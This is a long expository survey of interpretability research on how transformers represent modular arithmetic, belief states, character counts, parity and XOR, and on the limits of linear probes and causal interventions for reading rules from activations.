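The loop appears at the jump, whereas Nanda and colleagues found that their model came to depend on its frequencies well before the jump. These results may be compatible, because other frequencies faded from the embedding in Nanda and colleagues' model mainly during the final clean-up, when test loss fell. A loop that the model was already using might become detectable only once those other frequencies stop obscuring it. The estimated number of dimensions in Tang and colleagues' activations also dropped at the jump, from more than 20 to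 about 5, much like the falling rank in Mehendale and Chopra's experiments. Tang and colleagues describe their approach as observational, so it can't establish whether the loop causes the model to generalize.

### Belief states

Researchers found the circles by examining trained models, but a theory of prediction lets them work out a shape in advance. Suppose a source moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The belief state is the set of probabilities that a perfect predictor would assign to the hidden states, given only the symbols so far. Each new symbol changes these probabilities by Bayes' rule. With three hidden states, the three probabilities add up to one, so every belief state is a point in a triangle.

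In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) calculated these points for a three-state source called Mess3. The points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They then trained a transformer to predict the source's next symbol and used linear regression to look for the fractal in its activations after the last layer. They found it in a two-dimensional plane within the 64-dimensional activation space.

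Shai and colleagues shuffled the belief states among the strings to test whether a regression with 64 inputs was flexible enough to fit any picture. With the shuffled states, the regression placed every string near the centre of the triangle. With the correct states, a regression fitted on 20 percent of the data reproduced the fractal on the other 80 percent.

Their second source has XOR built into it. The Random-Random-XOR process emits two random bits and then their XOR, over and over. One possible output is

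0 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 1,

which consists of 011, 110 and 101. No two bits in the output are correlated, and the predictor isn't told where the groups of three begin.

If the first three bits are 010, they can't be a complete group, because 0⊕1 is 1. Two possibilities remain, and the belief state gives each a probability of 1/2. The last 0 may be the first bit of a new group, in which case the next bit is random. Or the last two bits may be the random pair 1 and 0, in which case the next bit must be 1. The chance that the next bit is 1 is therefore 3/4. If the next bit is 0, the second possibility is ruled out, which determines where the groups begin.

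The process has five hidden states and 36 distinct belief states. Some of these belief states give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. For example, after the first bit of a group, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. A predictor still has to store the first bit, because the third bit equals the second if the first was 0 and is its opposite if the first was 1.

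Shai and colleagues could recover the 36 belief states only by joining the activations from all layers of the trained transformer into one vector. The distances between the recovered points closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) but matched differences in next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The activations therefore contained information beyond what was needed to predict the next bit.

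The last layer can drop such information because its output is used only for the next prediction. It is harder to interpret why the middle layers also lack the full set. Different layers may each hold part of the belief state, or the longer vector may simply give the regression more inputs to fit. Shai and colleagues report the shuffled and held-out tests for Mess3, but not for this source. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the Random-Random-XOR task perfectly but doesn't represent the belief states linearly, so correct prediction doesn't guarantee this geometry.

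Shai and colleagues did not test whether the model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A transformer can't follow that rule literally within a layer, because the rule processes symbols one after another and attention processes them all at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) adapted the equations to this limit for a family of sources simple enough to analyse. The adapted equations predicted the attention pattern, the embeddings and what each head adds to the residual stream, and the trained models matched these predictions in detail. The equations therefore describe how attention could build the right shape, which goes further than finding that shape in the activations.

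### Sources made of several parts

The number of possible hidden states grows quickly with the number of independent parts in a source. Five parts with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states. A full belief state over these needs 242 dimensions, because the probabilities add up to one. A separate belief about each part needs only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions in total.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on such a source. Each token was one of 432 numbers that encoded the outputs of all five parts, but nothing in the data indicated this. By the end of training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the activations, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. Each part had roughly two dimensions of its own, nearly perpendicular to those of the others.

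Separate beliefs about each part lose information when the parts are correlated. XOR is an extreme example. If a predictor has only the information that two hidden bits differ, each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Two separate beliefs would record only those even odds and lose the fact that the XOR is 1.

The 2026 study created milder correlations by replacing some tokens with random ones. At every noise level, the models first settled on about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. When the noise was strong, they later added more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information. If transformers have the same early preference on other tasks, it could delay learning whenever the answer depends on a combination of parts, as parity does, but these experiments did not test that.

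### A curved count line

A trained model's count line can be curved. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. If the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42, the model can add "tin" but not "aluminum". It has to track the number of characters since the last line break, although it receives tokens of varying length rather than single characters.

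The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve in about six dimensions, although a linear probe recovered the count well (R² = 0.985). Removing those six dimensions made the model worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens. Replacing the part of the activation that encoded the count with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

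Later in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single linear threshold can determine whether the word fits. This only requires comparing two quantities, while computing parity from a count requires much more precision. Probes for the character count were typically off by about five, which is accurate enough for line breaks but not for telling odd from even.

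In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026), Chaudhari trained a small transformer to break lines at one fixed width and found that the curve and its influence on the output developed together. Early in training, removing the dimensions that would later hold the count had no effect. As the curve took shape, removing them did more and more harm, and the model began to break lines accurately.

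The count may have the most influence in layers where its shape is less clear. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) looked for the curve in the language model Gemma 3 4B and found a smooth spiral at layers 18 to 22, counting from zero. But interventions had more effect in the first six layers, where the positions formed a compressed line and were hard to tell apart.

Todd and colleagues reversed the usual method by training a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to have the right shape. The character count in this model follows a rough helix, and removing the helix's three dimensions made the model's line breaks much worse. They fine-tuned the model to bring its activations closer to a perfect helix, without scoring its answers, and the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers reduced it to 4.6.

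Copying only the improved helix back into the original model barely changed the error, which fell to 12.9. Copying other low-dimensional parts of the activations, or later layers, recovered much of the gain. The original model does use its helix, but most of the improvement came from changes that training made outside the helix.

### Predicted, noticed and tested

| Shape | Source of the idea | Test by intervention |
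|---|---|---|
| Circles for modular addition (Nanda and colleagues) | Noticed in a trained model | Passed |
| Pizza lines (Zhong and colleagues) | Noticed when the clock formula did not fit | Passed, on single circles |
| Disc and torus (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues) | Derived from the known form of the neurons | None |
| Loop in the embedding (Tang and colleagues) | Expected from the known circles | None |
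| Belief states, including Random-Random-XOR (Shai and colleagues, 2024) | Predicted from the source | None |
| Separate beliefs about each part (Shai and colleagues, 2026) | Predicted from the source | None |
| Character-count curve (Gurnee and colleagues) | Noticed in a trained model | Passed |
| The same curve during training (Chaudhari) | Expected from earlier models | Passed, but only later in training |
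| Character-count helix (Todd and colleagues) | Expected from earlier models | Removal harmful, copying nearly useless |

Researchers have not causally tested the shapes that theory predicted most precisely, and most of the shapes that have passed a causal test were first found by inspection. The Random-Random-XOR process would be a good setting for a causal test of a predicted shape. After the first bit of a group, a researcher could shift the activations from "the first bit was 0" to "the first bit was 1", moving them only along the directions that encode the belief state. If the model uses those directions, its prediction for the second bit should stay at 50 percent, and its prediction for the third should flip.

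## Parity and XOR in pretrained language models

The number 100 is even, but as a string of bits it has parity 1. Evenness depends only on the last digit, so computing it is about as simple as copying one bit, while parity depends on every digit. Pretrained language models, which learn mostly by predicting the next token in ordinary text, separate even numbers from odd ones very reliably. But GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, got the parity of a five-bit string wrong when it answered without written reasoning.

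### Fourier peaks in number embeddings

Many language models have a single token, and so a single embedding, for each number from 0 to 999. A Fourier transform measures how strongly these embeddings repeat with a given period as the numbers increase. For period 2, it adds up the N embeddings with alternating signs:

F = (e(0) − e(1) + e(2) − e(3) + …) / √N = (√N / 2) · (average even embedding − average odd embedding).

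The power at period 2 is the squared length of F, so a peak there means even and odd numbers have different average embeddings.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, other language models such as Mamba, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. Counts of how often each number occurs in the training text have the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. A peak can therefore result from the statistics of the text alone.

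A peak also doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can separate even numbers from odd ones. Fu and colleagues prove this by placing the numbers along a line. For period 2, they put each odd number 1 unit to the right of the even number before it, and start each new pair a distance B to the right of the previous pair.

| B | Positions of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Best accuracy of one threshold on 0 to 999 |
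|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0, 1, 0.001, 1.001, 0.002, 1.002 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 1.2, 2.2, 2.4, 3.4 | 50.1% |

In both rows the average odd number lies exactly 1 unit above the average even number, so the power at period 2 is the same. But in the second row, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, as they do on the count line.

A probe's success depends on how far apart the classes are compared with the spread inside each class. Along a direction v, this ratio is

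J(v) = (variance of the class averages along v) / (variance within the classes along v).

It is about 12 in the first row and 0.000008 in the second. The Fourier spectrum determines the total variance of the class averages, but it doesn't show how much the members of a class vary in the same directions.

The theorem also has a converse. If there is no power at a period or its harmonics, the class averages coincide. Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can then beat chance, which is slightly too strong. On the three-bit count line, even and odd strings both have an average count of 1.5, yet the best single threshold is right 75 percent of the time. The conclusion does hold for probes fitted by logistic regression, as theirs were, because the loss is lowest at zero weights when equally large classes have the same average.

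### Which models have decodable remainders

To find out what makes remainders decodable, Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. They rated linear probes on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 100. For probes that distinguish even numbers from odd ones, a score of 96 means 98 percent accuracy.

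| Source of the number vectors | Even or odd | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Frequency of each number in the text | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The plain LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about a hundred times lower. Within classes, its embeddings varied 8,569 times as much in the widest direction as in the narrowest, as measured by variance, and this spread hid the periodic differences. Adding residual connections reduced that factor to 1,048 and made it possible to decode whether a number was even.

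The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, mattered less, and no optimizer was consistently better. The transformer scored 85 on the last digit with Muon and 72 with AdamW, whereas the recurrent model Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW.

The training text mattered a great deal. Fu and colleagues kept the transformer the same and removed different kinds of information about numbers:

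| Change to the training | Score on the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged for those of other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random, with overall frequencies kept | Chance |

The Fourier peaks were nearly identical in all seven cases. Number frequencies are enough to produce them, but decodable remainders require information about which words and numbers occur together. Evenness required less of this information than the last digit did, and still scored 85.9 when only one number was visible at a time.

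Fu and colleagues also probed eight released models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. Probes for evenness scored at least 99.4 in all of them. Probes for the remainder after division by 7, which depends on every digit, scored near chance in all but DeepSeek-V3, where they scored 84.4. In a test on numbers of up to six digits, the probes read a middle layer at the number's last token. The evenness probes worked again, but the probes for the remainder were at chance. The last token contains the last digit, so the model didn't have to combine tokens to represent evenness.

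Training on arithmetic alone can also make remainders decodable. In a model that added nine-digit numbers in three-digit chunks, each chunk of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000, and the probes for evenness and the last digit became nearly perfect. The probes stayed near chance when every number fit into one token, because the model did not need to compute such a remainder.

Whether remainders can be decoded also depends on the number base. In models trained on addition in base 15, probes could decode remainders for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16 they could decode none, although the last digit still determines whether a number is even. So a property that depends on a single digit isn't necessarily linearly decodable. Fu and colleagues suggest that models encode remainders in bases 10 and 15 because 10 and 15, unlike 16, are each the product of two smaller numbers with no common factor greater than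 1, so one remainder problem can be split into two easier ones.

Fu and colleagues count Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition among the studies that inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra. But Nanda and colleagues also removed the relevant directions and measured the damage. A spectrum caused only by number frequencies would not explain that damage.

### From number codes to addition

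In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) followed the codes beyond the embeddings, through the layers of six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. Their probe scores the values 0 to 999 by combining sine waves, whose frequencies, heights and shifts it learns. They tested it on numbers in ordinary sentences that were not in its training data.

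The probe usually recovered the exact number with more than 90 percent accuracy. Most of the weak results came from the first and last layers, where the information was spread over many more features. Probes trained on one middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B also worked well on other middle layers, so the encoding changes little across them. A number's exact value determines whether it is even, but testing whether the model uses this parity information requires an intervention.

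In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) carried out such interventions on Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions like "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and so could answer by rotating six steps.

To show this, Feucht and colleagues patched the activations that held the result of a month question into an ordinary addition problem. In more than 60 percent of cases, the model then gave the sum, such as 14, or the sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. Even when the model had given the wrong month, patching often revealed the right sum. The circle of months was easy to find at the word "August", but the model did the addition at the last position, where the circle was not yet reliably present.

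The sum appears in the feed-forward block of layer 18 of 32 (in the paper's numbering). The model encodes it in waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, whatever the task. Changing these waves to encode a different number shifted the model's answers for months, weekdays and hours as well as for plain addition. However, Feucht and colleagues had to make the waves ten times their natural size, so other information probably contributes to the answer.

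Addition depends mostly on 28 of the neurons in this block, about 0.2 percent. Removing them reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while removing all the others in the block reduced it only to 86 percent. Two of the 28 respond to parity. One is active when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other only when two even numbers give an even sum. When Feucht and colleagues removed just these two, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. The model therefore uses its even-odd code, at least to refine its answer.

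Computing the parity of a sum is a small case of XOR, since the sum's parity is the XOR of the two numbers' parities. Llama's feed-forward block is well suited to this because each neuron multiplies two functions of its input, so one neuron can compute the product that XOR requires. In the month, weekday and hour tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons depend on one number mainly through the first factor and on the other number through the second.

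Evidence from GPT-2 Small is harder to interpret. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a second network to approximate GPT-2's feed-forward blocks with sparse features. When the first year in a prompt was odd, as in "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", one feature raised the scores of even years and lowered those of odd years. The task only requires a later year, so it gives no reason to prefer even ones.

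The same feature was also active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons" and "right or wrong". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, with odd and even as one example. The researchers selected the feature using a single prompt and calculated its direct effect on the output scores. They didn't remove it, so they haven't shown that the model depends on it.

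### Bit strings with and without written reasoning

None of this helps much with the parity of a bit string, where the model has to combine all the digits. When asked for the parity of 11000 without written reasoning, GPT-5.2 answered 1, although the string has two ones and its parity is therefore 0. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, found this error while measuring the model's zero-error horizon, which is the largest problem size up to which a model solves every instance with a fixed prompt.

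For parity, the size is the length of the string. The December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 4. It was right on all 30 strings of one to four bits and wrong on at least one of the 32 strings of five bits. Guessing would get all 30 right about once in a billion attempts, but a model could easily memorize 30 answers.

By design, a single mistake ends the horizon, so a horizon of 4 doesn't show how often the model fails at five bits. The horizon can also change with the wording of the prompt. On multiplication, Qwen2.5-14B's horizon ranged from 26 to 43 across five prompts. Sato argued that larger Qwen2.5 models rely less on memorized answers and more on rules, because their wrong answers to multiplication problems more often differ from the right one by a multiple of ten. This method can't show how GPT-5.2 approached parity, because each input has only one possible wrong answer.

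The way a model divides text into tokens may add to the difficulty. Llama 3 has one token for each number up to 999, so it can receive 110 as a single symbol. It would then need to have memorized that symbol's parity before combining it with others. Sato did not test whether separating the bits helps, and tried GPT-5.2's reasoning mode only on a different task, checking whether parentheses balance.

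He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested whether open reasoning models need the content of their written reasoning. They asked the models for the product of a series of even permutations of five objects, a problem like parity but with 60 possible results instead of two. When the researchers erased the chain of thought before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. Small transformers trained from scratch to write out every intermediate product were right at all lengths tested, from 8 to 128 steps, but their accuracy also fell to chance without the chain. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points.

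Scores with written reasoning also depend on how a study treats long answers. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), which tests Qwen3 models on parity and other tasks with reasoning on and off, counts any answer longer than 32,768 tokens as wrong. Its parity scores with reasoning therefore depend on both whether the model can compute parity and whether it finishes within that limit.

He and colleagues use a theorem to explain why a chain is needed. One pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth. They call the best accuracy such circuits can reach on a task the task's ceiling. If the replacement for a chain doesn't depend on what the model wrote, the model's accuracy can't exceed that ceiling, however it was trained.

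The highest accuracy a transformer can reach on parity depends on its numerical precision. If precision grows slowly with the input length, the transformer's circuits belong to TC⁰, which includes parity, so the maximum is 100 percent. If precision is fixed, they belong to AC⁰ and can do little better than guess on long strings. In both cases, a small circuit can store the answers for all 32 five-bit strings, so GPT-5.2's error on 11000 reflects what the model learned rather than a limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass.

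### XOR of unrelated features

Computing XOR is useful to a model in the parity tasks, but linear probes can also recover XORs that have no obvious use. Marks observed this in 2024 and argued that such XORs should make probes unreliable on new kinds of data. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses both the observation and the argument.

The main experiment used about 3,000 statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", half beginning with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Each statement has three yes-or-no features: whether it begins with Alice, whether it contains "not", and whether it is true. The probes used Llama-2-13B's activation at the final full stop, about a third of the way through the model. They were trained on 80 percent of the statements and tested on the rest.

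Probes for the XOR of two features were perfect or nearly perfect. A probe that computes OR instead of XOR is right on three of the four combinations, so the baseline is 75 percent rather than 50. One XOR, of "contains not" and "is true", has a natural meaning: it indicates whether the statement would be true without the "not", which a model may well need. The XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" has no such meaning, but the probe recovered it too.

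A network can make XOR decodable without computing it on purpose. Any quantity g that depends on two yes-or-no features a and b has the form

g = α + βa + γb + δab.

If δ is not zero, a probe that can also read a and b can isolate the product ab and compute XOR as a + b − 2ab. Suppose a neuron's activation is g = a + 0.1ab, so it responds to a slightly more strongly when b is present. Then 21a + b − 20g equals XOR on all four inputs. Small interactions like this are hard to avoid. For example, if one attention head carries information about both features, its attention weights must add up to one, so attention to either feature can reduce attention to the other.

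Random networks produce such interactions too. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that random features make arbitrarily complex targets linearly recoverable, given enough dimensions. On this view, a probe can succeed on XOR even if the model learned nothing about it in training.

A control experiment suggests that training made the XOR easier to recover in Llama-2-13B, so randomness isn't the whole explanation. After the model's weights had been shuffled within each matrix, probes could still recover the name and the word "not", but the probe for their XOR did no better than 75 percent. The trained model may have learned many useful features that each correlate a little with the XOR of a and b, and the probe adds them up. Another possibility is that early layers compute many combinations because later layers might use some of them.

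These XORs could mislead a probe for a simpler feature. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a using only examples where b is 0. On these examples, a and a⊕b are identical, so the probe can rely on both. When b is 1, they are opposites. If a shifts the activation by ±1 along one direction and the XOR shifts it by ±s along a perpendicular one, a probe that weights each direction by the difference it saw in training gives scores of

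±(1 + s²) when b = 0, and ±(1 − s²) when b = 1.

With s = 1, the two signals cancel and the probe does no better than chance. With s = 1/2, the score falls from 1.25 to 0.75 but keeps the right sign. The probe should therefore generalize as long as the XOR varies less than the basic feature, though it would tolerate less noise.

This appears to be the case in Llama-2-13B. "Contains not" and "begins with Alice" line up with the first and third strongest directions of variation in the activations, while their XOR becomes visible only from about the sixth onward. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's. A probe trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to statements with it, where the XOR has a meaning the model could use.

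*Compressed Computation* gives a similar explanation based on a toy network that computes AND. Both a single input and the XOR of two inputs can be linearly decoded from this network, but the squared readout weights add up to about 46 for the single input and 267 for the XOR. Probe training usually penalizes large weights, so if both features fit the training data, the probe should learn the single input.

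Later attempts to find such XORs had mixed results. In another language model, probes recovered the name and the sentiment of Amazon reviews with more than 90 percent accuracy, but reached at most 75 percent on their XOR, no better than predicting their OR would. In the small model Pythia-70M, a probe exceeded 75 percent only in the last layer, at one training checkpoint. The effect also can't extend to every combination of features, because there are too many XORs to give each an independent direction. Thirteen features have 8,178 XORs of two or more features, while an activation in Llama-2-13B has only 5,120 dimensions.

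## Can a rule be read from activations?

A network can compute XOR with two hidden units, and even those two units allow more than one correct explanation. For bits a and b, let

u = ReLU(a + b), v = ReLU(a + b − 1), score = u − 2v,

with an answer of 1 whenever the score is above 1/2.

| Input | u | v | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

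Two explanations are right about every input. In the first, the network counts the ones and folds the count line at 1, so that counts of 0 and 2 give the same answer. Here u is the count, and v is the amount by which the count exceeds 1. In the second, the network uses logic. A positive u means "at least one bit is 1" (OR), a positive v means "both bits are 1" (AND), and the answer is 1 when OR is true and AND is false.

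Activation patching may not separate the logical explanation from the counting explanation. Suppose a researcher copies u from a run on 11 into a run on 10. Now u is 2 and v is 0, so the score rises from 1 to 2 and the answer is still 1. The logical explanation predicts this answer, because OR was true before the change and after it. It also predicts the answer correctly for all six combinations of u = 0, 1 or 2 with v = 0 or 1. But only the counting explanation predicts the rise in the score, so a researcher has to compare scores, not just answers, to tell the two explanations apart.

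Solutions can also differ in their wiring. Suppose two hidden units each apply a single threshold to two bits and output 0 or 1, and a third threshold unit combines them. One solution computes OR and NAND (true unless both bits are 1) and joins them with AND. Another uses one unit to detect "only the first bit is 1" and one to detect "only the second bit is 1", and joins them with OR. Any other solution is one of these two with the units swapped or a unit's output inverted.

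This ambiguity is general. Researchers usually look for an explanation either by listing candidate algorithms and trying to find one in the network, or by isolating a circuit (the part of the network that produces the behaviour) and interpreting it. According to Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that neither method gives a unique answer, since a circuit can fit several algorithms and an algorithm can fit several circuits.

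Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't break the tie between the two threshold solutions, which are the same size, and finding the smallest circuit in a large network is computationally intractable. Fixing the level of detail helps more. If a researcher requires an explanation to account for scores as well as answers, the logical explanation of u and v fails. Similarly, van Rossem and Saxe's recurrent networks have redundant states, so the large automaton and the two-state automaton both describe the same network. Which one is right depends on how much detail the description should keep.

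### When the map does the computing

To find parity in a layer, a researcher needs a map from the activations to a variable called "parity". If the map can be any function, it can compute parity itself.

Suppose the embeddings hold only the raw bits a and b. We can map (a, b) to (p, b), where p = a⊕b, without losing information, because a = p⊕b. On the input 10, p is 1. If we change p to 0, keep b at 0, and map back to bits, the new a is 0⊕0 = 0. The later layers then receive 00 and output 0, which matches the new p. The same happens on every input, provided that the later layers compute XOR correctly. The intervention therefore gets a perfect score for finding parity in the embeddings, even though no layer has computed it yet.

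Sun and Toneva summarize a much broader version of this, which Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025. Under mild assumptions, researchers can match almost any algorithm to a network if they allow every possible map.

The standard reply is to restrict the map. A linear map can't turn two raw bits into their XOR, so the trick above fails. But a restriction can also hide real structure. A linear map misses parity when odd and even cases alternate around a hexagon, and Sun and Toneva caution that linear comparisons may describe curved shapes poorly. Even a linear map can find too much if it has enough dimensions to work with, which is one reason probes recover XORs that a model has no apparent use for. *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (2026) similarly warns that a measurement can score well because it is flexible enough to fit the data, rather than because it detects what it was meant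 to detect.

Another problem is that studying one component at a time can miss the rule. In the two-head construction by Rajaraman and colleagues, someone who studied either head alone would correctly conclude that it tracks the count, but would miss that the sum of the two gives parity. An explanation has to cover all the parts that produce the answer. The best evidence for it is that the model still works when the activations predicted by the explanation replace the model's own.

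### A restricted map that fits large models

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a map of this restricted kind on whole models. They suppose that a network represents a list or sentence as a set of elements, each tied to a position. Every element has a vector f and every position has a vector r. To tie them together, the formula multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r (the tensor product, written ⊗). It then adds up the results and applies one linear map:

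W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

McCoy and colleagues fit these vectors to a network's activations, then replace the activations with the formula's output and run the rest of the network.

The formula is strict enough to fail. If positions count from the left, for instance, the representation E has to satisfy

E(QMZ) − E(QS) + E(VS) = E(VMZ),

because subtracting QS and adding VS exchanges the first letter and cancels everything else. Nothing forces a network to obey this. In recurrent networks trained to reverse lists, positions counted from the left gave a poor fit. Positions counted from both ends gave one so good that the networks reversed at least 99.98 percent of lists correctly in each of ten runs.

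In the largest test, McCoy and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, short programs and three kinds of sentence rewriting. They replaced the activations at every layer for the part of the input that changes, and average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on every task. They also edited single elements, such as changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8 percent of the time, and the average across 31 types of edit was 90.3 percent.

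McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the formula had captured a system or just a separate code for each pairing of element and position. They left some pairings out when fitting the formula, such as the letter C in third place. If the network coded each pairing separately, the formula could do no better than chance on the unseen ones, which means being right at most once in n! attempts for n of them (one in six for three). For GPT-OSS-20b, it clearly beat this baseline on five of the six tasks, all but arithmetic, when many pairings were new.

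McCoy and colleagues conclude that the models are approximately symbolic. They trained a decoder to reconstruct sentences from the activation at the final full stop. The decoder was right 71 percent of the time on activations from the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, and 96 percent of the time on the formula's version of those activations. They take this to mean that the activations contain the symbolic structure plus noise, which the formula removes.

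However, the formula only describes how a network stores its input. McCoy and colleagues don't claim to explain how the network builds or uses that representation. When the elements are bits, the formula is a sum with one term per bit. No linear readout of such a sum can give parity, for the same reason that no linear classifier can compute XOR. So even if the formula perfectly fit the activations just before the parity computation, we could still learn nothing from it about how the network computes parity.

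It could still help show which method a parity model uses. In networks trained to sort letters, where the input order doesn't matter, McCoy and colleagues got a good fit after giving every position the same vector r. For bit strings of a fixed length, this version of the formula places every string on a straight line, at a point set by its number of 1s. A good fit in a parity model would mean that the layer keeps the count and drops the order. The formula should fit badly if the model instead combines neighbouring blocks in a tree.

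### One model, two published explanations

In 2023 the researcher Stephen Casper trained a one-layer transformer on a secret labelling rule and challenged others to recover the rule from the model. The rule assigned a label of 0 or 1 to each pair of whole numbers x and y from 0 to 112. When all 12,769 pairs are plotted on a square, the labels form regions with borders defined by inequalities. These borders include the line x + y = 133 and the curve x² = 200√y. The model labelled 98.6 percent of the pairs correctly.

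The first team to publish a solution examined the residual stream between the attention block and the feed-forward block. Two directions there were enough to predict 97.4 percent of the model's answers. The label was 1 roughly when a pair's values along both directions passed a threshold, so the feed-forward block worked much like an AND gate. When the team held the attention weights at their average, the value along each direction became the sum of two numbers, one looked up for x and one for y. The resulting four lists of 114 numbers reproduced 91.5 percent of the full model's labels.

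To test this account, the team used causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever an explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. For example, if a pair fails the first threshold, the answer is 0 regardless of the second, so the team could swap the second value. All the permitted swaps together lowered accuracy only from 98.6 to 94.1 percent. The team concluded that the model had mostly memorized the regions and filled in the gaps between training points, without ever learning the inequalities. Casper accepted this as a solution but added an asterisk because nobody had recovered the rule.

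A second analyst disagreed later that year. Along any row of the picture (one value of x), the label changes at most twice. Of the 1,024 feed-forward neurons, one coloured whole rows, one coloured the left part, and two coloured the right part in different colours. Added together, these four neurons matched 98.7 percent of the model's answers. The analyst interpreted this as a coherent algorithm that identifies the type of row and then finds where the colour changes. Attention also mattered more than the first team had expected. With all eight heads held at their averages, the model gave its usual answer in 92.9 percent of cases, and letting one head vary raised this to 97.1 percent.

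The two accounts are closer than their conclusions suggest. Suppose a neuron switches on when f(x) + g(y) passes a threshold, where g rises with y. The neuron is then active in the right part of each row, and f(x) sets where that part starts. This is a procedure, but f and g can still be lists of memorized values. The second analyst similarly suggested that the model uses a coherent algorithm for the rows and interpolates the cutoff points. The analyst also built a transformer by hand that used a similar mechanism and reproduced every label. This proves that the mechanism can work, but the trained model may use a different one.

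Neither analysis found the formula that generated the labels, and it probably isn't in the model. A researcher who knew the formula and searched for it with a flexible enough map might still have concluded that the model contained it.

Parity is a better task for this kind of dispute. In Casper's picture, neighbouring points usually have the same label, so a model can do well by giving each new point the label of the points near it. That doesn't work for parity, because flipping any one bit changes the label. If a model is right on nearly all new strings, the open question is which procedure it learned.

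### A correct map behind wrong turns

A model can also contain the right structure and still give wrong answers. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. The models received a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, and predicted the next turn. The best one chose legal turns 99 percent of the time, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its answers had many impossible streets. They concluded that the model was far from learning the real map.

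Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same model and disagreed. For each intersection, they took the average activation when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. By comparing new activations at one layer with these vectors, they identified 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy.

They then tested whether the model uses the vectors. They chose two intersections that are each one move from the same destination but need different moves to reach it. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's vector and added the second's. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the model then chose the correct move for the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8 percent of cases when they used the vectors of random intersections.

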